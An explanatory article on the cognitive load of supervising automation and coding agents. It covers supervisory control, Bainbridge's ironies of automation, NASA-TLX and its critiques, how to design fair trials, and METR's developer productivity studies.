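# Cognitive Load and Competition Between People and Autonomous Agents

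## How automation changes the work of the person in charge

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do. Organisations adopt it for speed, cost or safety, and often to reduce someone's mental work as well. The person usually stays involved, instructing the machine, watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong, which takes mental effort too. Automation can also create competition between the person and the machine over her attention, control of the task, or the job itself. Psychologists and engineers have studied these effects for decades, at first mostly in control rooms and cockpits. They now also arise in software development, where programs write code.

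*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer running three coding agents at once. One builds a user interface feature, another hunts a server-side bug, and the third writes tests. The agent working on the bug stops to ask a question while the others carry on. When the interface agent finishes, the developer reads the result and asks it to add a dark colour theme. The example is invented, but eight of the 14 developers the researchers interviewed usually ran three sessions at a time. The researchers chose all 14 because they had experience of running several sessions at once.

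When she wrote the code herself, she typed it, ran it and fixed it. Now she does a good deal that she did not do then. She

- cuts the job into pieces that can proceed side by side, works out which piece must wait for another, and writes down for each agent the relevant files, the constraints and what counts as finished
- keeps the agents apart, often with a separate copy of the code for each, so that one does not overwrite another's changes
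- takes notes on what she told each agent and what it has tried
- looks across several windows for a progress indicator that has stopped moving
- decides whose question, error or finished work to deal with first
- approves or refuses single actions, such as running a command or reading a file
- reviews code that she did not write.

Approving an agent's actions is a different job from reviewing its code. A command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

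Some tasks on the list are not new, since developers have long reviewed their colleagues' work. But a developer who writes a function herself learns what it does and what state the project is in as she writes. When agents write the code, she has to acquire that knowledge as a separate task. She also loses the pauses in her work. One developer in Long and colleagues' interviews recalled having idle minutes while code compiled, but with five or six agents running he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

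### Agents and supervisory control

An *agent* is a machine or program that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal without a command for each one. A coding agent and a drone that works out its own route to a destination are both agents, but a spelling checker is not. Most current AI agents rest on large language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these agents are attractive mainly because they need little specification and can proceed in many ways, and that this is also part of what makes them difficult to oversee, since nobody can list in advance everything they might do.

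Some engineers want to distinguish more sharply between automated and autonomous agents. *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents*, a talk abstract from the engineering society IEEE SMC, concludes that autonomous agents should be designed without the demands that automated agents place on people. That requirement is reasonable, but the developer's three agents do not meet it, because they still need her answers even though they choose their own steps.

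Her work with them is *supervisory control*, in which a person instructs an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Engineers commonly divide this work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening, and learning from the outcome. The developer's list closely matches this breakdown, although the term developed in work on vehicles and industrial plants.

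How much supervision is left to a person depends partly on the *degree of automation*, which is how much of a task the machine does. The degree rises as the machine goes further from gathering information towards acting, and as the person has less say. When a test fails, for example, a program might only flag the failure, or it might also explain the cause, propose a repair, or make the repair and report afterwards. Each of these steps is a higher degree of automation than the one before. Making a repair unless the developer objects is also a higher degree than waiting for her consent. Designers choose the degree, and they can give one product a high degree for one function and a low degree for another.

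### Why attention runs out

*Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, the small store that holds whatever she is using at the moment. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually call it mental workload.

In 1973 Daniel Kahneman described attention as a general pool of mental effort. Each task draws on the pool according to its difficulty, and when one task takes most of it, anything else the person is doing suffers. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Christopher Wickens contrasts this graded view with an older one, in which attention was a single channel that handled one task at a time. But a single pool does not explain why people can drive and listen to the radio far more easily than they can drive and read, even when the radio programme is harder to follow than the text. Kahneman himself noted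 interference between tasks that total demand could not explain.

Wickens's multiple-resource theory accounts for such cases by dividing the pool along four lines:

- perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response
- spatial material uses different resources from verbal material
- hearing uses different resources from seeing
- within seeing, focal vision, which reads text, differs from ambient vision, which senses movement and keeps a walker upright.

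Two tasks interfere with each other less when they fall on different sides of these divisions, but they can still interfere. For example, listening to speech and reading text use different senses, but both require processing language.

A simple version of the theory puts numbers on this. Give each task a demand *D* of 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. Let *C* count on how many of the four lines the two tasks need the same resource. The predicted interference is then

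*I* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + *C*,

which runs from 0 to 8. Suppose the developer is reviewing a difficult change (2) when another agent displays a short written question (1). Both tasks consist of reading and thinking in words with focal vision, so *C* is 4 and the total is 7. If a voice reads the question aloud, the clash between senses disappears and the clash within vision goes with it, which leaves 5. These scores are only an illustration, and Wickens warns that the model ranks arrangements against one another without telling a designer whether any of them is acceptable.

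The theory has done fairly well in tests. In a driving simulator, a version of the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in how much a side task disturbed drivers' responses to hazards, although the test covered only nine combinations of road and side task. The same version predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because it left out ambient vision and partly because drivers prioritized steering over other things. Knowing what two tasks require is therefore not enough to predict which one a person will neglect.

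Performance breaks down once demand exceeds a person's capacity. Below that point, the person has spare capacity for unexpected events, which Wickens regards as the ideal state, although attention can drift if demand falls too low (underload). The theory of separate resources is mainly useful when demand exceeds capacity, where it helps predict how much two tasks will interfere with each other.

The same limits restrict *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on it, because an operator has to take in information and interpret it before she can be aware of anything. Mitchell and colleagues list an agent's goals, its plan over several steps, what it has already done and its current state, and someone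 approving the agent's actions needs all of these in mind at each decision. If she supervises three agents, she has to keep track of all this for each one. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues concentrated on one window, and when he came back to another, he could neither remember nor find what he had told the assistant there.

### Bainbridge's ironies

If attention is scarce, automating a task should free a person's capacity for harder work or emergencies. This works as long as the person actually stops doing the task and the machine doesn't create a new one.

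In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the second condition usually fails. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can specify and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks, which nobody has planned as a job, are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

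Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, without the overshooting and correcting typical of a novice. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and the extra corrections add to his load when something is already wrong with the plant. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and it develops only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not match.

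The operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge called this "working storage" and stressed that it includes predictions and decisions the operator has already made and will need again, not just readings. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. An operator who must respond at once to an alarm has no time to do this, so he acts on minimal information.

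Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a human operator. She cited vigilance research from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster than they can and to take more factors into account. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the designer had considered their judgement inadequate.

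Automation takes over the easy parts of the job, and the hard parts become harder because the person in charge no longer does the easy ones. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge based her five-page argument on other people's studies and on cases she knew, and some of it applies to the developer better than the rest. The half-hour limit fits less well because it concerns displays on which little happens, whereas three coding agents produce text all day. Her point about checking fits much better, because agents now generate steps and output faster than a person can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note. A chemical process keeps running while the operator thinks, but a developer can usually halt an agent and read, and Bainbridge granted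 that people who are free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point about the loss of skill is the most likely to apply. Mitchell and colleagues hold that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight depends on, though they describe the evidence for AI agents as still emerging.

### What person and agent compete for

The operator Bainbridge describes suffers mostly from having too little practice and too little to look at. A person and an agent can also interfere with each other directly, and what a designer can do about it depends on what they are competing for.

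People and agents most often compete over attention, which can happen even when they disagree about nothing. An agent's question arrives while the developer is reading something else, and nothing in either task ensures that she turns to the more important one. In Long and colleagues' interviews, the signals developers most reliably missed were requests for clarification and errors, which called for an immediate response. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a further difficulty, the multitasking effect. People use automation so they can do other work, so the better it serves that purpose, the less they look at it.

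A *control conflict* occurs when a person and an agent act on the same thing with incompatible goals, as when a developer restores a setting that an agent keeps changing, or a driver steers one way and the car the other. Agents can also conflict with each other. In one of Long and colleagues' worked examples, two tasks alter the same file, and their planning tool recommends doing them in sequence. Uncertainty about who is doing what makes problems more likely. Bainbridge compared it to a human team without a clear allocation of responsibility. She also quoted a 1972 observation that people were willing to leave most assignment decisions to a computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that holds generally, people are more likely to take control when they have less attention to spare.

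Operators can compete with automation for the task itself and the status it brings. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much workers value their skill, which assures them that they could take over if they had to and gives them status among colleagues and outside work. An operator whose job is reduced to monitoring is still responsible for the process but no longer gets the practice needed to take over. Bainbridge thought this was why such workers held out for high pay, which was the last symbol of a status their job no longer supported. One plant is little evidence of how common this reaction is, but it shows that operators may turn down automation even when it would spare them work.

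Fixing one kind of competition can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Giving two agents separate copies of the code stops them from overwriting each other's work, but someone has to merge the copies later. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing it in sequence would have. An agent that never interrupts its supervisor doesn't compete for her attention, but it may still take over the part of the job she most wanted to keep.

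Researchers have found that automation can reduce or add to the load on the person in charge, and sometimes does both for the same person. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed generally reported a lighter workload with agents, but many still found supervising those agents mentally demanding. The earlier studies that Bainbridge reviewed also had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An average over such cases would be of little use to a designer, who needs to know the conditions under which an agent relieves the person in charge or gives them more to do.

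## Measuring cognitive load and making a fair comparison

To find out whether an agent reduces the cognitive load on the person in charge, researchers have to compare that person's load with and without the agent. They cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they ask people to rate it, give them a second task to see how much capacity the first one leaves, or record physiological signals. Each method can mislead, and different methods often give different results for the same work.

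### NASA-TLX

Most researchers who ask people about their load use the NASA Task Load Index, or *NASA-TLX*, a questionnaire developed in the 1980s with aviation in mind. It has six scales that combine into one score. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland reviewed ratings of ten possible factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, and settled on mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. After finishing a task, the person marks each scale from 0 to 100. A high mark always means more load, so a high mark for performance means she thinks she did badly.

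She also compares the scales in pairs. There are 15 possible pairs, and for each one she picks the scale that is closer to what she personally means by workload. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5. With *r* for the rating on each scale, the score is

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

People use the word "workload" for very different parts of their experience, so the questionnaire has weights. Hart (2006) reports in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that the weights made the score more sensitive and reduced the variation between raters.

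Suppose a developer rates a job she did by hand and a similar job she did with a coding agent. The numbers are invented.

| Scale | Weight | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 60 | 35 |
| Effort | 3 | 65 | 50 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 45 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Weighted score** | | **59** | **54.3** |
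| **Plain mean** | | **45.8** | **45** |

When she does the job by hand, the weighted sum is 350 + 240 + 195 + 60 + 40 + 0 = 885, and dividing by 15 gives 59. Using the agent lowers the weighted score by almost five points but the plain mean by less than one. Mental demand and frustration go up, and she is less satisfied with the result. The weighted score falls only because she feels less time pressure and makes less effort.

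Suppose a colleague gives the same ratings but cares more about frustration than about time pressure, so frustration gets a weight of 4 and temporal demand a weight of 1. Her score is 59.3, compared with the first developer's 55. The same experience counts as relief for one developer and as extra load for the other, so anyone who reports a total should also report the six ratings.

Many researchers leave out the weights and add or average the ratings, a version known as Raw TLX. Hart found 29 studies that compared it with the original. Some found it more sensitive, some less and some the same, and she concluded that "you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version gives more insight at a reasonable burden to participants. For an agent's designer, the separate ratings are probably more useful than either overall score because they help locate the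 problem, and high frustration calls for different fixes than high time pressure.

### Secondary tasks and bodily signals

A questionnaire either interrupts the work or relies on memory, whereas a secondary task measures load during the work. The developer might press a key whenever she hears a tone, and slower responses suggest that her main work leaves less spare capacity. Her responses can slow even when extra effort keeps her main work looking fine. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) mentions another advantage of this method, that time has a true zero. A delay of 800 milliseconds is twice a delay of 400, but nobody can show that a rating of 60 represents twice the load of a rating of 30.

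The drawback is that the extra task may itself add to the load, as Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX*. According to Wickens's theory, a tone also competes only weakly with reading, so a developer could be struggling with difficult code and still respond to the tone quickly. A written question would be a more sensitive test, but would disturb her more. Whoever runs the test has to tell people which task takes priority and check that the main work doesn't suffer.

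Researchers can estimate cognitive load from bodily signals without asking the person to report it. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers measure the strength, or power, of the signal in different frequency bands. In many laboratory tasks, theta power (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) rises over the front of the head as people hold more in working memory. Alpha power (roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second) tends to fall, especially towards the back of the head, as a task demands more visual attention. With mental effort, the pupils widen and the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly.

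Factors other than cognitive load also affect all these signals. Pupils react strongly to light, so moving from a dark code editor to a white web page can look like a drop in load. Standing up or getting angry raises the heart rate. Jaw and eye movements contaminate an EEG recording, and alpha power also changes with drowsiness. Kuo and colleagues report no consensus on which signal is most reliable. Even so, researchers have recorded EEG from people using coding agents, and some systems adjust their automation in response to signals of load.

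### Why the measures disagree

Ratings, secondary tasks and bodily signals often don't rise and fall together, as they would if they all measured one quantity. Matthews and colleagues describe a study in which people's ratings and the readings from five kinds of sensor were largely independent. They also summarise four simulation studies, with tasks such as controlling a nuclear plant or operating unmanned vehicles. Harder conditions always raised the ratings and changed at least one bodily measure, but the pattern of bodily changes differed in each setting. In some cases, harder work made the heartbeat more variable and reduced fast EEG activity, the opposite of what researchers usually take as signs of high load.

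Matthews and colleagues think that poor measurement explains some of this disagreement but not all of it. The measures also capture different things. A rating depends on what a person notices and later remembers about her own state. Performance on a secondary task depends on how much capacity she has left at that moment, and her heart rate depends on how aroused she is, whatever the reason. Someone who watches a reliable agent for an hour may rate the work as hard because staying alert is tedious, while her heart rate stays low. Hart cites research in which people found watch-keeping very demanding even though almost nothing happened.

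Load and performance also don't always change together. Extra effort doesn't improve results when a task is very easy or close to impossible. Between these extremes, heavier load should go with worse results, but when Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX ratings with ten performance measures from demanding tasks, they found the expected relationship for only four. People's ratings of their own performance matched the actual results on seven of the ten.

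Measures of cognitive load may agree better when researchers follow the same person across tasks than when they compare different people, which is a good reason to compare each person with herself. It also makes sense to choose a measure that fits the concern. Reaction time on a secondary task is more relevant than a questionnaire to whether an operator could cope with an emergency, but if the concern is that people go home exhausted, it is better to ask them. Combining two measures that disagree into one number hides the disagreement.

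### The case against NASA-TLX

These disagreements lie behind the most basic criticism of NASA-TLX, that nobody knows what it measures. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.) Some researchers treat workload as a real state that nobody can observe directly, so different measures of it should agree. Others treat it as a convenient summary of how demands relate to results, which gives no reason to expect NASA-TLX scores to match heart-monitor readings. Babaei and colleagues also tested NASA-TLX alongside a questionnaire built on Wickens's theory, using a typical computer task. They found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either detected the differences HCI researchers care about.

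De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, accepts much of this but argues that concepts like workload exist to make predictions and need not correspond to anything inside the person. Matthews and colleagues, De Winter among them, say that workload scales have proved useful in detecting dangerous levels of demand, comparing interfaces and predicting whether an operator can take on more tasks. This defence is reasonable, but it covers only the uses that someone has tested. For a developer with several coding agents, a study would need to show that her scores predict something that matters, such as the errors she misses.

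Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) argue in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* that averaging the ratings makes sense only if the steps on the scales are equal. If a rating of 70 means only "more than 60", nobody can say how many points of frustration make up for ten points of time pressure. This is why the invented developer and her colleague got opposite results from the same ratings. The objection is much weaker against single scales, because a developer who raises her frustration rating from 40 to 60 is reporting more frustration even if the steps are unequal.

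Critics have also complained that the six scales overlap and that they don't belong together. Hart answered the first complaint by saying that the scales all measure some aspect of the same thing. But Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, point to earlier statistical work suggesting that the scales may not form a good single measure. They replaced frustration with emotional demand, and performance with the demand of monitoring one's own performance. The second change looks useful for studying supervisors. Hart has warned that a modified questionnaire needs its own validation, and that calling it NASA-TLX makes results hard to compare.

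The original development work has gaps too. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on people and robots, lists no reliability figure for the 1986 version in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). Hart answers that independent researchers have since evaluated the questionnaire many times.

She concedes that a rating depends partly on what the person did just before, and that people stretch or shrink the scale to fit the tasks in the experiment. To address this, she recommends giving everyone the same reference tasks or instructions and controlling the order of the work. She also thinks researchers are a long way from a general "redline", a score above which load is too high. A score of 54 can therefore suggest that a job was less demanding than one the same person rated 59 under the same conditions, but it can't show that the job is acceptable.

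### A fair trial

The baseline should be the same kind of work done by hand, with the tools people used before the agent. A developer who repeats a task already knows the answer, so she needs two tasks of matching difficulty. Half the participants should start with the agent and half without it. Kuo and colleagues used three versions of each task, which allow six possible orders, and put 18 people in each group so that equal numbers followed each order.

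The output has to be equal as well. People can lighten their load by accepting worse work, and an agent makes this easy because its work often looks finished. The organisers should fix a standard in advance, for example that the code passes a set of tests and satisfies a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote it. They should then count everything it takes to reach that standard, including instructing the agent, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work. They should also decide whether to measure load per job or per day. If an agent halves the time each job takes and the manager doubles the number of jobs, each job may feel lighter without the day feeling any lighter.

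Average cognitive load can hide short peaks. Suppose a developer's load is 40 for fifty minutes and 100 for the ten minutes in which three agents need her at once. Her average is 50, the same as if she had worked at a steady 50, but she is far more likely to make a mistake in those ten minutes. A short rating every few minutes, or a secondary task, would show both the peak and any long stretches of underload, but a single questionnaire at the end probably wouldn't.

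Participants need enough practice that the trial doesn't mainly measure the effort of learning a new tool. They should practice both with and without the agent until their times and ratings level off. Practice without the agent matters because someone who has delegated her coding for a year may be out of practice at working by hand, which would make the agent look better than it is.

Most importantly, the agent has to fail in some of the trials, and only after it has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice implies that failure does the most harm at that point. A trial without failures leaves out the hardest part of the supervisor's job, and frequent failures are also a poor test because they keep her on guard. The organisers should record whether she notices the failure, how long she takes to recover and how heavy her load is meanwhile. Only the first failure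 is a real surprise, so a larger trial needs more people rather than more failures per person. If a failure could hurt someone, the trial should take place in a simulator.

### Setting performance against load

Sometimes equal output is impossible to arrange, because the agent changes what people can achieve. Researchers then use efficiency measures, which compare performance with load. They first put both on a common footing by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, written *z*. Efficiency is then

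*E* = *z*(performance) − *z*(load).

If a team performs 0.5 standard deviations above average and a member's load is 0.2 standard deviations above average, her efficiency is 0.3. A negative value means performance was lower than expected for her load.

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) used this measure with 28 US soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team carried out ten simulated combat missions over five days. A team had two squads of seven, each with three drivers, three gunners and a commander, and each squad ran one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. In half the missions, a decision support system alerted the soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a planned manoeuvre, and they could use another tool to hand tasks to one another. After each mission, they filled in NASA-TLX without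 the performance item. Performance was judged by how quickly the whole team finished.

Efficiency was about half a standard deviation higher with the system. The team whose members knew one another less well improved more, from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other went from −0.27 to −0.07. The soldiers also used more words associated with insight and spoke in a more positive tone. Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, but commanders benefited much less. Mullins and Fiore suggest that commanders still had to evaluate the system's suggestions before passing them on. Team members shared a finishing time, so differences between roles must come from the load ratings. The commanders' smaller benefit therefore fits the idea that the system left them with extra checking, but there were only four commanders.

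The study can't show whether the system made anyone's work lighter. Mullins and Fiore report load and finishing time only as a combined score, which could rise because of less load, faster missions or both. They describe the gains in performance as outweighing increases in individual workload. Their point that a heavier load can be worth it is fair, and an army might accept one, but someone who wants to lighten people's work needs to see load reported separately. The study also lacked a manual baseline, since in every mission gunners had automatic target recognition and the robotic vehicles steered themselves. With only two teams, the difference between them could have many causes besides familiarity.

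### Developers at their ordinary work

Controlled trials leave out meetings, interruptions and the freedom to choose one's tools. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, studied 21 developers over four days of ordinary work at two sites of the software company SAP in 2025. The developers logged 382 tasks on paper, noting when each started and ended, whether they used generative AI, and how heavy the load was on a seven-point scale. They also wore a wristband that recorded heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature.

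Tasks with AI were rated about one point higher than tasks without it, after the researchers adjusted for task type, task length and differences between developers. The type of task mattered more. Development work was rated about 1.4 points above miscellaneous activities and 0.6 above meetings and other collaboration. Ratings rose by roughly 0.4 points for each extra hour a task took.

The wristband did very little to improve the prediction of the ratings. Of its 11 bodily measures, only the variability of skin temperature helped, explaining another 1.4 percentage points of the variation. That improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers grouped the seven-point ratings into low, medium and high. Heart rate and skin conductance made no detectable difference, although the study could have missed small effects. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues conclude that wristbands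 may help evaluate tools across many people but are less suited to judging individuals.

The extra point doesn't prove that AI made the work harder, because the developers chose when to use it and may have turned to it for harder tasks. A task's type and length are only a rough guide to its difficulty. The researchers also encouraged at least an hour of AI use a day, and they recorded only whether someone used AI, not how. Most of these developers had used such tools for a year or less. In 2025 the tools were mainly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to someone supervising several agents.

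When asked a general question, the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort than working without it. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people answer such questions from memory, giving more weight to recent or striking events, while a rating of one task is tied to that task. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed generally reported a lighter workload with agents, but they were also looking back. Such surveys are good evidence of whether people like a tool, but they can't replace ratings made task by task.

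### Forecasting load by simulation

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Kuo and colleagues tried using AI agents to predict people's NASA-TLX ratings. They recruited 162 people, who each did one of three tasks: drafting an email, buying things on a mock website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of the task, a version that was more complex in itself, and a version with needless obstacles, such as an email attachment full of irrelevant text. Agents running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the ratings. The estimates came closest to people's ratings when the researchers told the agent to imagine being a human and had it do the task before rating it.

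With that method, the correlation between the agents' average ratings and people's reached 0.834 for the chatbot task, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the figure covers all six scales together, and an agent can raise it somewhat just by knowing that desk work is mentally but not physically demanding. The agents' raw ratings were also far from people's. On the basic email task, people's six ratings added up to 288 on average, and the agents' to 57. Kuo and colleagues could correct much of the error with a simple formula, but they derived the formula from the same human ratings they tested it on, so it might do worse on a new task.

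The agents correctly rated both altered versions as harder than the basic one, but were less good at judging which was worse. On the website, people's ratings added up to 158 for the complex version and 201 for the one with needless obstacles, while the agents' ratings added up to 185 and 150. The agents' ratings did not account for the nuisance of product names that appeared only when the pointer moved over them. The agents also reversed people's order on the email task, as did two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, though people's ratings of the two versions differed only slightly there.

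A designer could use such a simulation to check whether one change makes an interface harder to use before testing it with participants. Using it to choose between two designs that are awkward in different ways is much riskier, and Kuo and colleagues advise caution there. They don't propose it as a replacement for studies with people. None of their tasks involved watching an agent work reliably for a long time and then catching its mistake, so their results don't show whether a simulation could predict cognitive load at that moment.

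## Counting the work an agent removes and the work it creates

A load rating can show that a job became harder or easier, but not which part of the job changed. To find that out, a designer has to list what the agent takes away from the person and what it adds. Time is the easiest unit to start with. A developer who hands a job to a coding agent saves the time the job would have taken her by hand (*H*). She spends time instructing the agent (*I*), monitoring it (*M*) and verifying its work (*V*). With probability *p* the work turns out to need repair, which takes her another *R* minutes. On average, her net saving is

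*S* = *H* − (*I* + *M* + *V* + *pR*).

Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. With the agent, she spends 8 minutes on instructions, 5 on monitoring and 15 on verification, and three jobs in ten need a 50-minute repair. Her average is 8 + 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 43 minutes per job, so she saves 17. If the code is harder to check, verification might take 25 minutes and half the jobs might need repair. Her average would then be 63 minutes, and she would lose 3. In this invented example, the agent could be equally fast in both cases, because its speed affects her total only through the time she spends waiting for it.

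The time per job also varies widely around the average. When verification takes 15 minutes, a job that goes well takes her 28 minutes and one that goes badly takes 78, so she either saves 32 minutes or loses 18. The agent saves time overall as long as fewer than 64 per cent of jobs need repair. If verification takes 25 minutes, the limit drops to 44 per cent.

The estimate of *p* is easy to get wrong because it depends on how well she checks the code. If she skims it, fewer jobs will seem to need repair, and the account will look better than it is until someone finds the errors.

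### Five kinds of new work

Someone who does a job by hand rarely has to describe all of it in words. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compared direct manipulation (changing something on the screen itself, for example by dragging it) with editing by written instruction and with a tool that offered both. People reported markedly more load on the unweighted NASA-TLX when they could use only words than when they had both. Adding words to direct manipulation made no detectable difference to load. Describing a change seems to add the most load when it is the only way to make the change.

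Instructions also have to include things the person knows but has never written down. One developer in a 2025 trial knew that a certain line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to give the AI. Agents that read a project's files themselves need less explanation, but the person still has to tell them anything that isn't recorded there.

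Monitoring an agent can take little time or a lot, depending on what else the person does while it works. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, had 20 students work with a coding agent and with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions but leaves the rest of the work to the user. On tasks they solved correctly with the agent, the students spent 12.5 of the 27.9 minutes reading its output and writing to it. One complained, "im just kind of sitting there". A developer could do something else in the other 15 minutes, but she would need time to find her place when she came back.

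Verification is often the largest part of the work an agent creates. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers using code completion spent 22.4 per cent of their time verifying suggestions. They suspect that the share is higher with agents, which produce more at once, but could not measure it in their study. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) treats judging and refining generated code as a separate mental task. A developer who used to work out solutions now has to assess generated ones, and she may not be quick at this even if she is good at writing code.

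If the work fails the check, she can repair it, ask the agent to try again, or throw it away. Throwing it away wastes the effort she has already put into writing the instructions and checking the work. A developer in the 2025 trial spent at least an hour trying to solve one problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand.

Finally, she has to understand what the agent did. She does some of this during verification, but she can accept code that passes every test without knowing how it works. That leaves her more work later, when she has to change the code, and a count that stops when she accepts it will miss that work. In Chen and colleagues' study, 55 per cent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference was not statistically significant. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions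 in a file, and why. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites stronger evidence from students who built a website. Those who used an agent understood their code less well, and were less able to extend it, than those who used a chatbot.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known attempt to measure both the work AI removes and the work it creates is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, language models from early 2025.

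With AI, tasks took 19 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Screen recordings showed that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited (about 4 per cent of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up the AI's output (about 9 per cent). They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the changes Cursor generated, and three-quarters of them said they read every line.

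These conditions were unfavourable to AI. The developers knew their code so well that they could do the work quickly by hand, they relied on knowledge that was hard to put into a prompt, and their projects demanded high-quality code, which made checking the AI's output slow. They lost more time on tasks they already knew how to do. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or new projects, where the same tools might save a lot of time.

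The paper also considers whether developers were trading speed for ease. Some said working with AI felt like less effort, another noticed no difference, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial. A job can take longer and still be less tiring, but the trial did not measure cognitive load, so the question remained open.

METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers returning from the original trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on task time.

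METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants admitted to holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a 6 per cent speed-up overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain, but it has no data on the tasks that nobody submitted.

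Developers in the follow-up often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. When tasks overlap, adding up the time spent on each one counts some minutes twice, so it makes more sense to compare what a person finishes in a day or a week.

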